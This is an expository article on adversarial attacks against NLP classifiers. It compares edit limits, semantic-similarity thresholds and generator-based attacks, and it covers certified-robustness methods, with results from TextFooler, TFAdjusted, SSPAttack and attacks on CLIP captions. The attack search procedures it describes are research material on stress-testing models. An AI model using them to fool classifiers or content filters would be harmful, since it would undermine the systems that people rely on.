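# Limits on adversarial changes to text, and whether the distribution of training data can replace them

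## What an adversarial sentence is and why its distance from the original is limited

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they are usually right on text that resembles those examples. An adversarial sentence is one that somebody has written or altered to make a particular classifier, called the target model, get it wrong. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, correctly marks the review as negative, but marks it as positive when "film" is changed to "films".

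Researchers usually make adversarial sentences by altering a natural sentence, the original, and limit how much the altered version may differ from it. Others loosen the limit or do without an original. They use a generator, a model trained to produce sentences, and expect its training on natural text to keep the output natural. The two groups disagree about how far training data can replace the limits.

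### The definition

Morris and colleagues put the usual definition into a form that fits most attacks. In their definition, F is the target model, x is an original sentence that F classifies correctly, and x′ is the altered sentence. A goal function G(F, x′) returns yes if F gives the answer the attacker wants, which is any wrong answer in an untargeted attack and one particular wrong answer in a targeted attack. Each of the constraints C₁ to Cₙ is a yes-or-no function Cᵢ(x, x′) of the original and altered sentences. The attack succeeds if G and every Cᵢ return yes.

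Many constraints apply a threshold to a score to decide whether a sentence passes. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) requires four conditions at once: a semantic similarity S(x′, x) of at least τ, an unchanged core assertion, coherent language, and a wrong answer from the target model.

None of these conditions directly tests the correct label of x′, which is the label competent human readers would give it. The attacker knows the correct label of x and assumes that any x′ that meets the constraints has the same one. If this assumption is wrong, F may well be right about x′, in which case the attack has not found an error.

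Some definitions of an adversarial example don't require an original input. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial examples", now prefers to count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the change can be large, or there can be no change at all. The input also doesn't have to succeed, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

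### Why images allow a small number and sentences do not

The practice of limiting the distance comes from work on images, where the limit has a natural size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to react to a smaller change. Yet they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by ε = .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the encoding.

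Their explanation starts from a linear model, whose output depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. The shift grows with n even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so steps of .007, which are too small to see, shift the sum by about a thousand times the average size of a weight.

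An attacker either replaces a word or leaves it alone, so a reader who compares the two versions of a text will always find the difference. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) add in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that the distance between two images is straightforward to compute, but it is not clear how the distance between two sentences should be defined. If distance is the number of changed words, for example, replacing "good" with "great" counts the same as replacing it with "bad".

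Even for images, the limit on adversarial changes has not always kept them invisible. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to ε = .25, a quarter of the brightness range, which anybody can see. They justified this by noting that each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

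### Four kinds of constraint

Researchers who work on text had no numerical limit to adopt, so they wrote linguistic rules. Morris and colleagues sort these rules into four kinds and illustrate a violation of each using a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Kind of constraint | What it requires of x′ | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | the same meaning as x | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
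| Grammar | no new grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | few characters different from x | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | no sign of tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A sentence can pass one test and fail another. The winter line is grammatical and differs from the original by only a few letters, but it changes the meaning. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning but may make a reader suspicious, because Shakespeare never used the word, which was first recorded in 1806. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that fits a kindergartner's homework can look odd in an academic paper. Attackers choose which of the four tests to meet, so some misspell words on purpose and give up grammar, while others paraphrase whole sentences and give up overlap.

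Researchers enforce these rules with three kinds of limit. An edit limit caps the number or share of characters or words that may change. A meaning limit sets a minimum score for semantic similarity to the original. Grammar and non-suspicion are harder to define, so researchers often approximate them with a naturalness limit, which caps how unlikely or atypical the sentence may be under a model of natural text.

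### What the limits are for

The most practical purpose of the limit is to save labelling. Testing a classifier on new inputs requires knowing the right answers, and paying people to label every attack is slow and expensive. If x′ stays close enough to x, the researcher can copy the label. Goodfellow concludes that the bound should be as large as possible without changing the true class, because a larger bound tests the classifier on more of the input space. He calls it a common misconception that the changes are small in order to be imperceptible.

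Requiring an altered text to keep its original meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Such tasks are rare. Alzantot and colleagues tested a more ordinary task, classifying film reviews. They replaced words only with others close in meaning and capped the share of words changed. When they showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the responses matched the original label.

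*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports attacks on a system that draws pictures from captions. With no constraint on meaning, the search found captions that meant something quite different, and the system drew them correctly, so the attacks were invalid. Once the attacker could no longer introduce new dictionary words, the altered captions kept their meaning, apart from a few uncommon words that the dictionary did not list.

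Concealing the attack is a separate reason to limit changes to a sentence. Some attacks fail if a person reading the sentence becomes suspicious. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that many papers assume attackers need stealth, although some don't. Preserving the label and avoiding suspicion also require different limits. Badly misspelling an insult makes it look suspicious without changing its label. Rewriting a sentence fluently to mean the opposite does change the correct label, even though a reader would have no reason to suspect an attack.

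Limits also make results comparable. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the target model gives the answer the attacker wants, can only go up when the limits loosen. Morris and colleagues traced one attack's reported lead over another to looser limits rather than its search method. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the same problem now affects research on large language models. Research on images used simple limits, such as a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, which allowed quantitative comparison. Attacks on large language models almost always have no such limit, because any input might draw out a forbidden answer.

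Finally, a limit defines which inputs the defender has to handle. Gilmer and colleagues want the rules for attackers and defenders to be clearly stated and to give both sides a chance. A fixed set of inputs also makes it possible to prove that some attacks will fail. One defence for MNIST classifiers came with a certificate that, for 94.2% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause an error. Without a limit, it is unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of the prompt "please repeat" followed by harmful text. The model may well repeat the text, but this reveals no new weakness.

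Research on classifiers still uses these requirements. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) says an adversarial text should be misclassified and stay as similar as possible to the original, and its method tries to replace as few words as possible.

### Language models, perplexity and embeddings

Both the limits on adversarial changes and the proposed alternatives depend on a few tools for scoring text. A language model learns from a large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities. This product shrinks as sentences get longer, so researchers prefer perplexity, which corrects for length and is lower for more predictable text. A sentence of n words with probability p(x) has perplexity p(x)^(−1/n). For example,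 if the words of a three-word sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the sentence has a probability of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10, the same as if each word had been one of ten equally likely options.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a sentence. A good embedding method gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, so the distance or angle between two lists can roughly measure how much the sentences differ in meaning.

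Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, use both tools. They average the word vectors of the original sentence x and the altered sentence x′ to get embeddings v and v′, and require ‖v − v′‖ < γ₁. They also require |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ₂, where P is a language model trained on the same dataset as the classifier, so it measures how much a text resembles, for example, a spam message or a film review. Neither score detects every change. For instance, averaging ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding.

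### The rival idea

If a language model can measure how natural a sentence is, perhaps a generator can produce natural sentences from the start. Because it learned from natural text, its output should stay close to such text, and the attacker would have less need for outside rules.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that the usual attacks produce inputs a classifier is unlikely to receive, and that the text versions are often ungrammatical. They trained a generator on unlabelled natural data and searched its possible outputs for one that the classifier misclassifies. They still looked for an output close to an original input, but measured closeness in the generator's internal space instead of counting changed words.

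*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) drops the distance limit for images. Let o be an oracle that returns the answer people would give. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image x for which the model's answer F(x) differs from o(x). The paper explains that the older definition also required x to lie near a labelled image because researchers relied on that image's label to know o(x). In place of the nearby labelled image, the paper uses a generator that produces images of a requested class. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applies the approach to text.

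### What "close to the data" can mean

The claim that a generator "stays close to the data" can mean three different things. An example shows how they differ. The original sentence is a negative review: "The plot drags and the acting is poor."

The data distribution p(x) covers all the text the generator learned from and is a mixture of the classes, p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y). A sentence can therefore be probable under p(x) because it is typical of a different class from the original. For example, "The plot moves fast and the acting is superb" is a likely film review, but it is positive, so replacing a negative review with it would change the label. A high p(x) makes a sentence less suspicious but does not ensure that it keeps the original's label.

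An attack can instead require a sentence to be probable under the class distribution p(x|y), here the distribution of negative reviews. "I walked out after twenty minutes" qualifies, though it has nothing to do with the original. If the generator had the true class distribution, the label would be correct by definition. It has only an estimate, and the attack raises the share of mislabeled sentences by selecting for the generator's errors along with the target model's. Suppose there are two classes, the generator produces the wrong class 2% of the time, and the target model independently misclassifies 2% of sentences. If an attacker keeps only the sentences that the target model assigns to a class other than the requested one, half of them will be the generator's mistakes.

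Song and colleagues faced a similar problem. They generated digits that a certified classifier misclassified and had five people vote on the label of each one. The vote matched the intended label for 88.8% of the digits overall, but for only 57.3% of those intended as a 1. They therefore needed the human labelling that staying close to an original is meant to avoid.

An adversarial sentence can also be a probable rewording of the original, such as "The story is slow and the actors are weak." A paraphrase model supplies the probability p(x′|x) of the rewording. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trains such a model to fool a classifier, with a penalty for drifting from its starting distribution. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) recasts the ordinary distance limit as a probability distribution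 around the original, which the attacker multiplies by another distribution that favours inputs the target model gets wrong. A paraphrase model plays a similar role to the distance limit, since it also provides a distribution around the original, but its shape is learned from data. Because a paraphrase model may not preserve the meaning, *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) combines the drift penalty with a separate requirement that the original and the paraphrase imply each other.

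Gilmer and colleagues had already made much the same distinctions from the attacker's point of view. A "non-suspicious input" only has to look real. If the required content is a cat, a "content-constrained input" has to show a cat, but any cat will do, while a "content-preserving perturbation" has to show the same cat as the original image.

The claim that training can replace limits is about the generator's training data, since that shapes its output, but the target model may have learned from different data. Song and colleagues trained their generator on all of each dataset, including the test images, and their own classifiers on the training part alone, so the two sets overlapped heavily. With text, the two sets can differ much more. A generator trained on newspapers will write sentences that are ordinary in a newspaper but unlike anything a classifier of film reviews was trained on. If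 the classifier mislabels one of these sentences, the error shows that it performs poorly on unfamiliar text, not that it fails on the kind of review it learned from.

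## Limits on the number of edits

A program can count the edits between two sentences without interpreting them. An edit limit is therefore easy to state exactly and takes little computation to enforce, and researchers can use it in mathematical proofs. But a sentence within the limit can still have a different correct label from the original.

### Counting characters and counting words

The standard measure for character edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A program can compute it from left to right. If both texts start with the same character, the program drops that character from both and continues. If they start with different characters, it tries an insertion, a deletion and a replacement, counts one edit for each, and keeps the option that needs the fewest edits in total.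 For word edits, researchers often report the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the original.

| Original | Altered version | Character edits | Word edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd. | "film" becomes "films" | 1 | 1 in 10 words (10%) | kept |
| Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | "summer's" becomes "winter's" | 4 | 1 in 8 words (12.5%) | changed |
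| The plot drags and the acting is poor. | The story is slow and the actors are weak. | 21 | 6 in 8 words (75%) | kept |

An edit limit of four characters or 15% of the words would allow the "winter's" line and rule out the paraphrase, although only the paraphrase keeps the meaning. In the overview by Morris and colleagues, attacks that paraphrase whole sentences are the only kind without an edit limit.

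Whether to count characters or words depends on the attack. A character limit suits an attacker who misspells words, but it penalises synonyms, since replacing "film" with "documentary" takes many character edits but only one word edit. A limit set as a share of the words, rather than a fixed number, adjusts to the length of the text. One changed word is 10% of a ten-word review and 0.5% of a 200-word review.

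### From a limit to a list of sentences

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and an attacker can replace each with any of eight substitutes. If the attacker can change at most two words, there is 1 way to leave the sentence unchanged, there are 20 × 8 = 160 ways to change one word, and there are 190 × 8 × 8 = 12,160 ways to change two, since 20 words form 190 pairs. The total is 12,321 possible sentences. With no limit on the number of changes, each position has nine options, the original word and its eight substitutes, so there are 9²⁰ possible sentences, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

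A computer that runs the target model on 1,000 sentences a second would take about 12 seconds to get through the shorter list and nearly 400 million years to get through the longer one. If the attacker may also insert any number of words, the list is infinite.

The eight substitutes in this example may well come from word vectors learned from natural text. If so, data already determines which replacements the attacker can use, and the edit limit determines how many of them the attacker can combine.

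### Proofs that cover every sentence in the set

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one input by proving that no sentence in a given set changes the classifier's answer. The proof requires an exact definition of the set, which an edit limit provides.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) showed how to verify a model's robustness to every sentence an attacker can produce with up to δ substitutions, without checking each sentence separately. The attacker can replace characters with those on neighbouring keys or, in another version, words with synonyms. Even the short text "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 variants with up to three such typos.

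A neural network converts a sentence into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. For a limit of one edit, the method runs the original sentence and each one-edit variant through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every number there. For each later layer, it computes only ranges, using those from the layer before. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, for example, then 2a − b must lie between 1 and 4. The last layer gives a range of possible scores for each label. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no variant can change the answer.

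The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of edits, but the method still needs only the one-edit variants. Let x₀ be the vector for the original sentence and p the vector for a variant with one edit, so the edit shifts the vector by p − x₀. Huang and colleagues multiply each shift by δ, the number of edits, and replace p with x₀ + δ(p − x₀). A sentence with δ edits at different positions has the vector x₀ plus the sum of the δ shifts. This is the average of the corresponding δ new points, so it lies within the region they span, and the ranges cover it.

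The region also contains many points that correspond to no sentence, so the ranges are wider than they need to be and may overlap even when no attack exists. When they overlap, the method cannot determine whether an attack exists. To keep the ranges narrow, the researchers used a shallow network and trained it on its worst-case scores as well as its ordinary ones.

Interval bounds assume that every input has the same length, so they can handle replacements but not insertions or deletions, which shift all the characters after them. Allowing them also makes the set of possible variants much larger. In AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, an item has at most 722 variants with one keyboard typo, but up to 85,686 if the attacker may insert, delete or replace any one character. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids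 checking each variant by proving a limit on how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores.

Their proof uses the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of its closest rival. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG. With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, two edits cannot change the answer. To find G, the researchers start with the vectors that represent single characters. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a replacement swaps one for another, so an edit's effect is at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. Each later layer can magnify this effect by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and G is the product of all these bounds. During training, the researchers divide each layer's output by its own factor, which keeps G at or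 below 1.

The proof takes about a hundredth of a second per news item, while checking all the one-edit variants took 29 seconds. But the proof fails to confirm many items that do stay correct. The best classifier for AG-News was right on 74.8% of items. Checking every variant showed that 62.1% of all items stayed correct under any single edit, but the proof confirmed only 38.8%. At two edits, the proof confirmed 13.9% and the strongest attack the researchers tried left 46.5% correct, so the true figure is between the two. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

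Training for provability also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an ordinary version of the network was right 87.2% of the time, but the method could not certify any of its answers. The constrained version was right 66.6% of the time, and the method could certify its answers for 7.2% of the sentences. A classifier that always gave the same label would have been right 55.7% of the time.

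The method does not extend to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, partly because no finite G exists for them. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies a transformer differently. It deletes tokens (words or parts of words) at random, classifies the remaining text, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label.

A simplified case shows why random deletion limits the effect of an edit. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion, and the correct label gets 70% of the votes. If an attacker inserts one word, it is deleted 90% of the time, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as before. The correct label therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 70% = 63% of the votes. After three insertions it still has at least 51%, which is a majority. *AdaptDel* refines this method by deleting a larger share of longer texts, and its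 certificates also cover deletions and replacements. The median number of sentences covered by a certificate was up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods.

This certificate holds only with high probability, because the researchers estimate the vote from 4,000 random deletions. The probability depends on the defender's sampling, not on how likely the attacker's sentence is in natural text, so the guarantee applies to any sentence within the edit limit, however strange. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, also defines its guarantee by the number of changed tokens, but it counts only replacements.

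A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct label does too. If a classifier had to name the season in a line of poetry, a certificate for four character edits would prove that changing "summer's" to "winter's" doesn't change its answer, so it must get one of the two versions wrong. *AdaptDel* concedes that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning.

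### Whether a data distribution could supply the set

The data distribution p(x) could also define a set, for example all sentences with a probability of at least t. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so the set is finite, with at most 1/t members. But t has to be extremely small for the set to include ordinary sentences. A 20-word sentence with a perplexity of 50 has a probability of 50⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴, so a set that includes it could have as many as 10³⁴ members.

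Size alone would not rule out a proof, since interval bounds can cover sets that are too large to list. This works because every member of the set is close to one original, whose label is known. The probable sentences aren't all close to one original, and they don't share a correct label because p(x) includes sentences from different classes. Proving that the classifier gives them all the same answer would therefore show that it can't tell the classes apart.

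The class distribution p(x|y) would determine the label, but researchers have only a generator's estimate of it. A certificate for a set based on that estimate would require the classifier to repeat the generator's mistakes. Researchers would also need a new way to enclose the set, because all the methods described above start from a single sentence and allow a limited number of edits to it.

A distribution can support a guarantee about averages. If researchers draw 3,000 sentences at random, have people label them and find no errors by the classifier, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on that distribution is below 0.1%. This helps predict how the classifier will do on ordinary text. But an attacker searches for the sentences that the classifier gets wrong, and 0.1% of the probability can be spread over an enormous number of sentences.

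A distribution can also supplement an edit limit. In the example with 12,321 sentences, a language model could remove the improbable ones, and a computer could check the rest. The guarantee would be easier to obtain but weaker, since it would no longer cover misspellings and other odd text that an attacker might use. It would still need the edit limit to keep the list short and the original sentence to supply the label.

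### Minimising edits instead of capping them

Some attacks set no maximum but are designed to make the change as small as possible. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this in the hard-label setting, where the attacker sees only the target model's answer, not its confidence. Without confidence scores, the attacker can't tell which words bring the model closest to an error, so the method starts with a large change and then undoes as much of it as possible.

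The method first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the model gives a wrong answer. It then tests each replacement by putting the original word back. If the answer is still wrong, the replacement may be unnecessary. The method restores such words one at a time, starting with those that bring the sentence closest to the original in meaning, as long as the model still gives a wrong answer. It then tries to replace the remaining substitutes with synonyms that are closer to the original words and preserve the error. It repeats this cycle several times and returns the version with the highest similarity score.

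The attack's formal objective is to maximize semantic similarity, and keeping the number of edits low is a means to that end. Against BERT on short film reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0% and changed 10.6% of the words on average. It changed 2.5% on the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset. Liu and colleagues compared it with five other methods that all started from the same random replacements and so had the same success rate. One of them, TextFooler, changed 16.3% of the words in the short reviews.

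If an attack has no cap on edits, its success rate is not very informative by itself, and the share of words changed becomes the main result. The average share can be low even when the attack replaced nearly every word in a few sentences, so comparing the attack with a capped one requires knowing how many of its successes stayed within that cap.

Minimising edits can also favour changes that alter the correct label. If a classifier were never wrong, the only way to change its answer would be to change the correct label, which may take only one edit, such as inserting "not" or replacing "good" with "bad". Every successful attack on this classifier would be invalid, however few edits it took. Real classifiers make mistakes, but the better they are, the more often the smallest change that affects their answer will also change the correct label. *SSPAttack* relies on its synonym lists to exclude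 such changes, so the less accurate those lists are, the less meaningful its edit count is.

### When one letter makes a different word

The attacks on image prompts in *Robustness in Both Domains* show how a very tight edit limit can fail. The paper studies CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into embeddings in a shared space. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret its prompts. The researchers chose character edits because replacing whole words often changes the meaning. They cite an earlier word-replacement attack in which 56.5% of the altered sentences no longer meant the same thing.

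The attack searched for a caption within two character edits of the original whose embedding differed as much as possible from the original's. With no other constraint, it changed "bear" to "beer" and "grass" to "brass" in a caption about a grizzly bear. In other captions, "stop sign" became "shop sign", "bananas" became "bandanas", and a surfer's "wave" became a "pave". Maximizing the change in the embedding would favor real words with unrelated meanings. Stable Diffusion correctly drew what the altered captions described, so the attacks were invalid.

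The researchers adopted a rule from earlier work that forbids new English words. Their program counts the words in the caption that appear in an English dictionary and accepts an edit only if the count falls. The rule allowed the grizzly bear to become a "!rizzly bear" with "grads" in the background, because "grads" was not in the dictionary. The rule is crude, since it would reject a harmless change from "grey" to "gray" and accepts misspellings that any reader would notice.

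After comparing prompts and images by eye, the researchers concluded that the rule was necessary for image generation. They printed five captions that had gone wrong without it but did not report how often this happened. The examples show that a limit of two edits doesn't always preserve meaning.

They did not show the same for other tasks. When they tested how well CLIP finds images that match a caption, they applied the rule without checking what happened without it. The captions came from the same collection, so the same problem is likely. When they tested CLIP on sorting news items by topic, they left the rule out, following earlier practice. Changing a single word is less likely to alter the topic of a news item than the content of a one-line caption, but they did not check this either.

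They did compare the two options for training. To make the text encoder robust to small edits, they trained it to give an altered caption nearly the same embedding as the original. They then measured the effect on news items under attack and on ordinary photographs, which CLIP classifies by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a [label]".

| Training, with one character edit per caption | Correct on news items under attack | Correct on ordinary photographs |
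|---|---|---|
| Before training the text encoder | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| With new English words allowed | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| With new English words forbidden | 63.2% | 72.6% |

Dropping the rule against new words made the encoder slightly more resistant to attacks but seven percentage points less accurate on photographs. With two edits per caption, accuracy on photographs fell to 53.3% without the rule and to 70.5% with it. In a follow-up test on ten labels without the rule, stronger attacks during training moved the labels' embeddings closer together, as one would expect if the encoder had learned to treat "bear" and "beer" as the same word.

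## Limits on how far the meaning may change

A limit of two character edits allows "bear" to become "beer" but rules out a faithful paraphrase. Many attacks therefore also limit how far the meaning may change. The usual similarity scores come from models trained on natural text, so this limit already depends on training data. It is only as reliable as the model's scores on the odd sentences that attacks produce.

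### How the scores work

The simplest similarity score compares single words. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which a word occurs. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Words from similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they have opposite meanings, like "good" and "bad", which both often follow "the acting is". Many attacks use counter-fitted vectors, which researchers adjust after training to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

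Some attacks limit the distance between the vectors instead of the angle. Morris and colleagues point out that the two limits are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ. GeneticAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, allows a squared distance of up to 0.5, which is the same as a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. TextFooler, another attack that replaces words with synonyms, allows a cosine similarity as low as 0.5.

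These vectors give each word one position, whatever it means in a particular sentence. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used BERT to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, with up to 100 example sentences per word from Wikipedia. The neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" in the phrase "what I've experienced here" and "skilled" in "experienced sales rep".

A sentence encoder computes one embedding for a whole text, so cosine similarity can also compare two texts. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is the most common choice. Its scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs rated for similarity. A version of BERT trained for the task reached 0.865. Changing one word affects the embedding less in a longer text, so TextFooler encodes only the changed word and the seven words on either side.

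To compare two texts, BERTScore uses BERT to compute a vector for each word in context, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Because the vectors depend on context, the score can change when words are reordered, unlike a plain average of word vectors.

### Where the threshold enters the search

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the procedure that most word-replacement attacks follow. The attack lists candidate substitutes for each word and orders the words for replacement, usually by how much each one affects the target model's output. For each word in that order, it tries the candidates, discards those that break a constraint, and keeps a substitute that brings the model closer to an error. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer.

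The threshold therefore affects the search from the first replacement. If the threshold is high, many words have no permitted substitute, and the attack often reaches the end of the sentence without success. If it is low, each word can have dozens of candidates, and the attack uses whichever most disrupts the target model's prediction, whether or not it is a good synonym.

How far the meaning can change also depends on which sentence the attack compares with the new version. TextFooler uses the original, but BAE, which gets its candidates from BERT, uses the version just before the latest replacement. BAE's similarity threshold of 0.936 allows an angle of about 21 degrees per step. In a text short enough for the encoder to cover completely, three such steps in the same direction would add up to 62 degrees, a similarity of only 0.47 to the original.

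### Raising the thresholds until readers agree

In 2020 Morris and colleagues tested whether the thresholds then in use preserved meaning. They took successful attacks by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, 100 for each combination of attack and dataset, and showed each original text and its altered version to ten people. The readers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

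The question was worded to avoid a problem with *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler and asked judges whether the altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

Two examples from a random sample of ten attempts by TextFooler help explain the ratings. One negative review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and the attack changed "hardly" to "just". In another, a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling became "pompous enough". The classifier changed its answer both times, which seems reasonable because the substitutions changed what the reviews meant.

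To find better thresholds, the researchers asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the two words and chose 0.9 as the threshold for words. They then generated attacks at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 examples from each. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT sentence encoder, so it isn't directly comparable with thresholds for USE.

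TFAdjusted combines TextFooler's search method with these two thresholds and the grammar checker LanguageTool. The researchers ran both attacks against BERT on five datasets. IMDB, Yelp and MR contain reviews, and those in MR are single sentences. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns of the table show the results after the researchers removed one of TFAdjusted's thresholds.

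| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Success without the word threshold | Success without the sentence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
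| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

Success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The ratings rose, but the Yelp average of 3.94 was still below the researchers' target of 4. Because these are averages, some of the remaining sentences may have changed in meaning, even on MR.

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the IMDB reviews, slightly more often than TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. A sentence threshold that looks very strict can evidently leave an attacker almost unrestricted on long texts. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

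Readers also found TFAdjusted's examples harder to spot than TextFooler's. When they judged whether a text from MR was real or altered by a computer, they were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's examples and 58.8% with TFAdjusted's. Random guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But a strict threshold also removes good sentences, which may also explain the drop in success. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, objected that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 miss replacements that their own readers accepted at lower scores. The 10.6% on MR is therefore the share of reviews for which one search method found a sentence that passed one set of tests, not the share for which a valid attack exists.

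### Search methods and training under the same limits

TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but the two attacks differed in their search methods and their limits. To separate the effects of these differences, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits on 1,000 reviews from MR.

| Constraints | Success with TextFooler's search | Success with GeneticAttack's search |
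|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search was slightly better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser limits. The choice of constraints changed the success rate by about 80 percentage points, and the choice of search method changed it by no more than four. TextFooler's search was faster: under TextFooler's constraints, it ran the target model an average of 77 times per review, compared with 3,226 for GeneticAttack's search.

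The researchers also tested whether better adversarial sentences make better training data. From the 9,595 training reviews in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to a copy of the original data and trained BERT five times on each version. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust when the researchers attacked it again.

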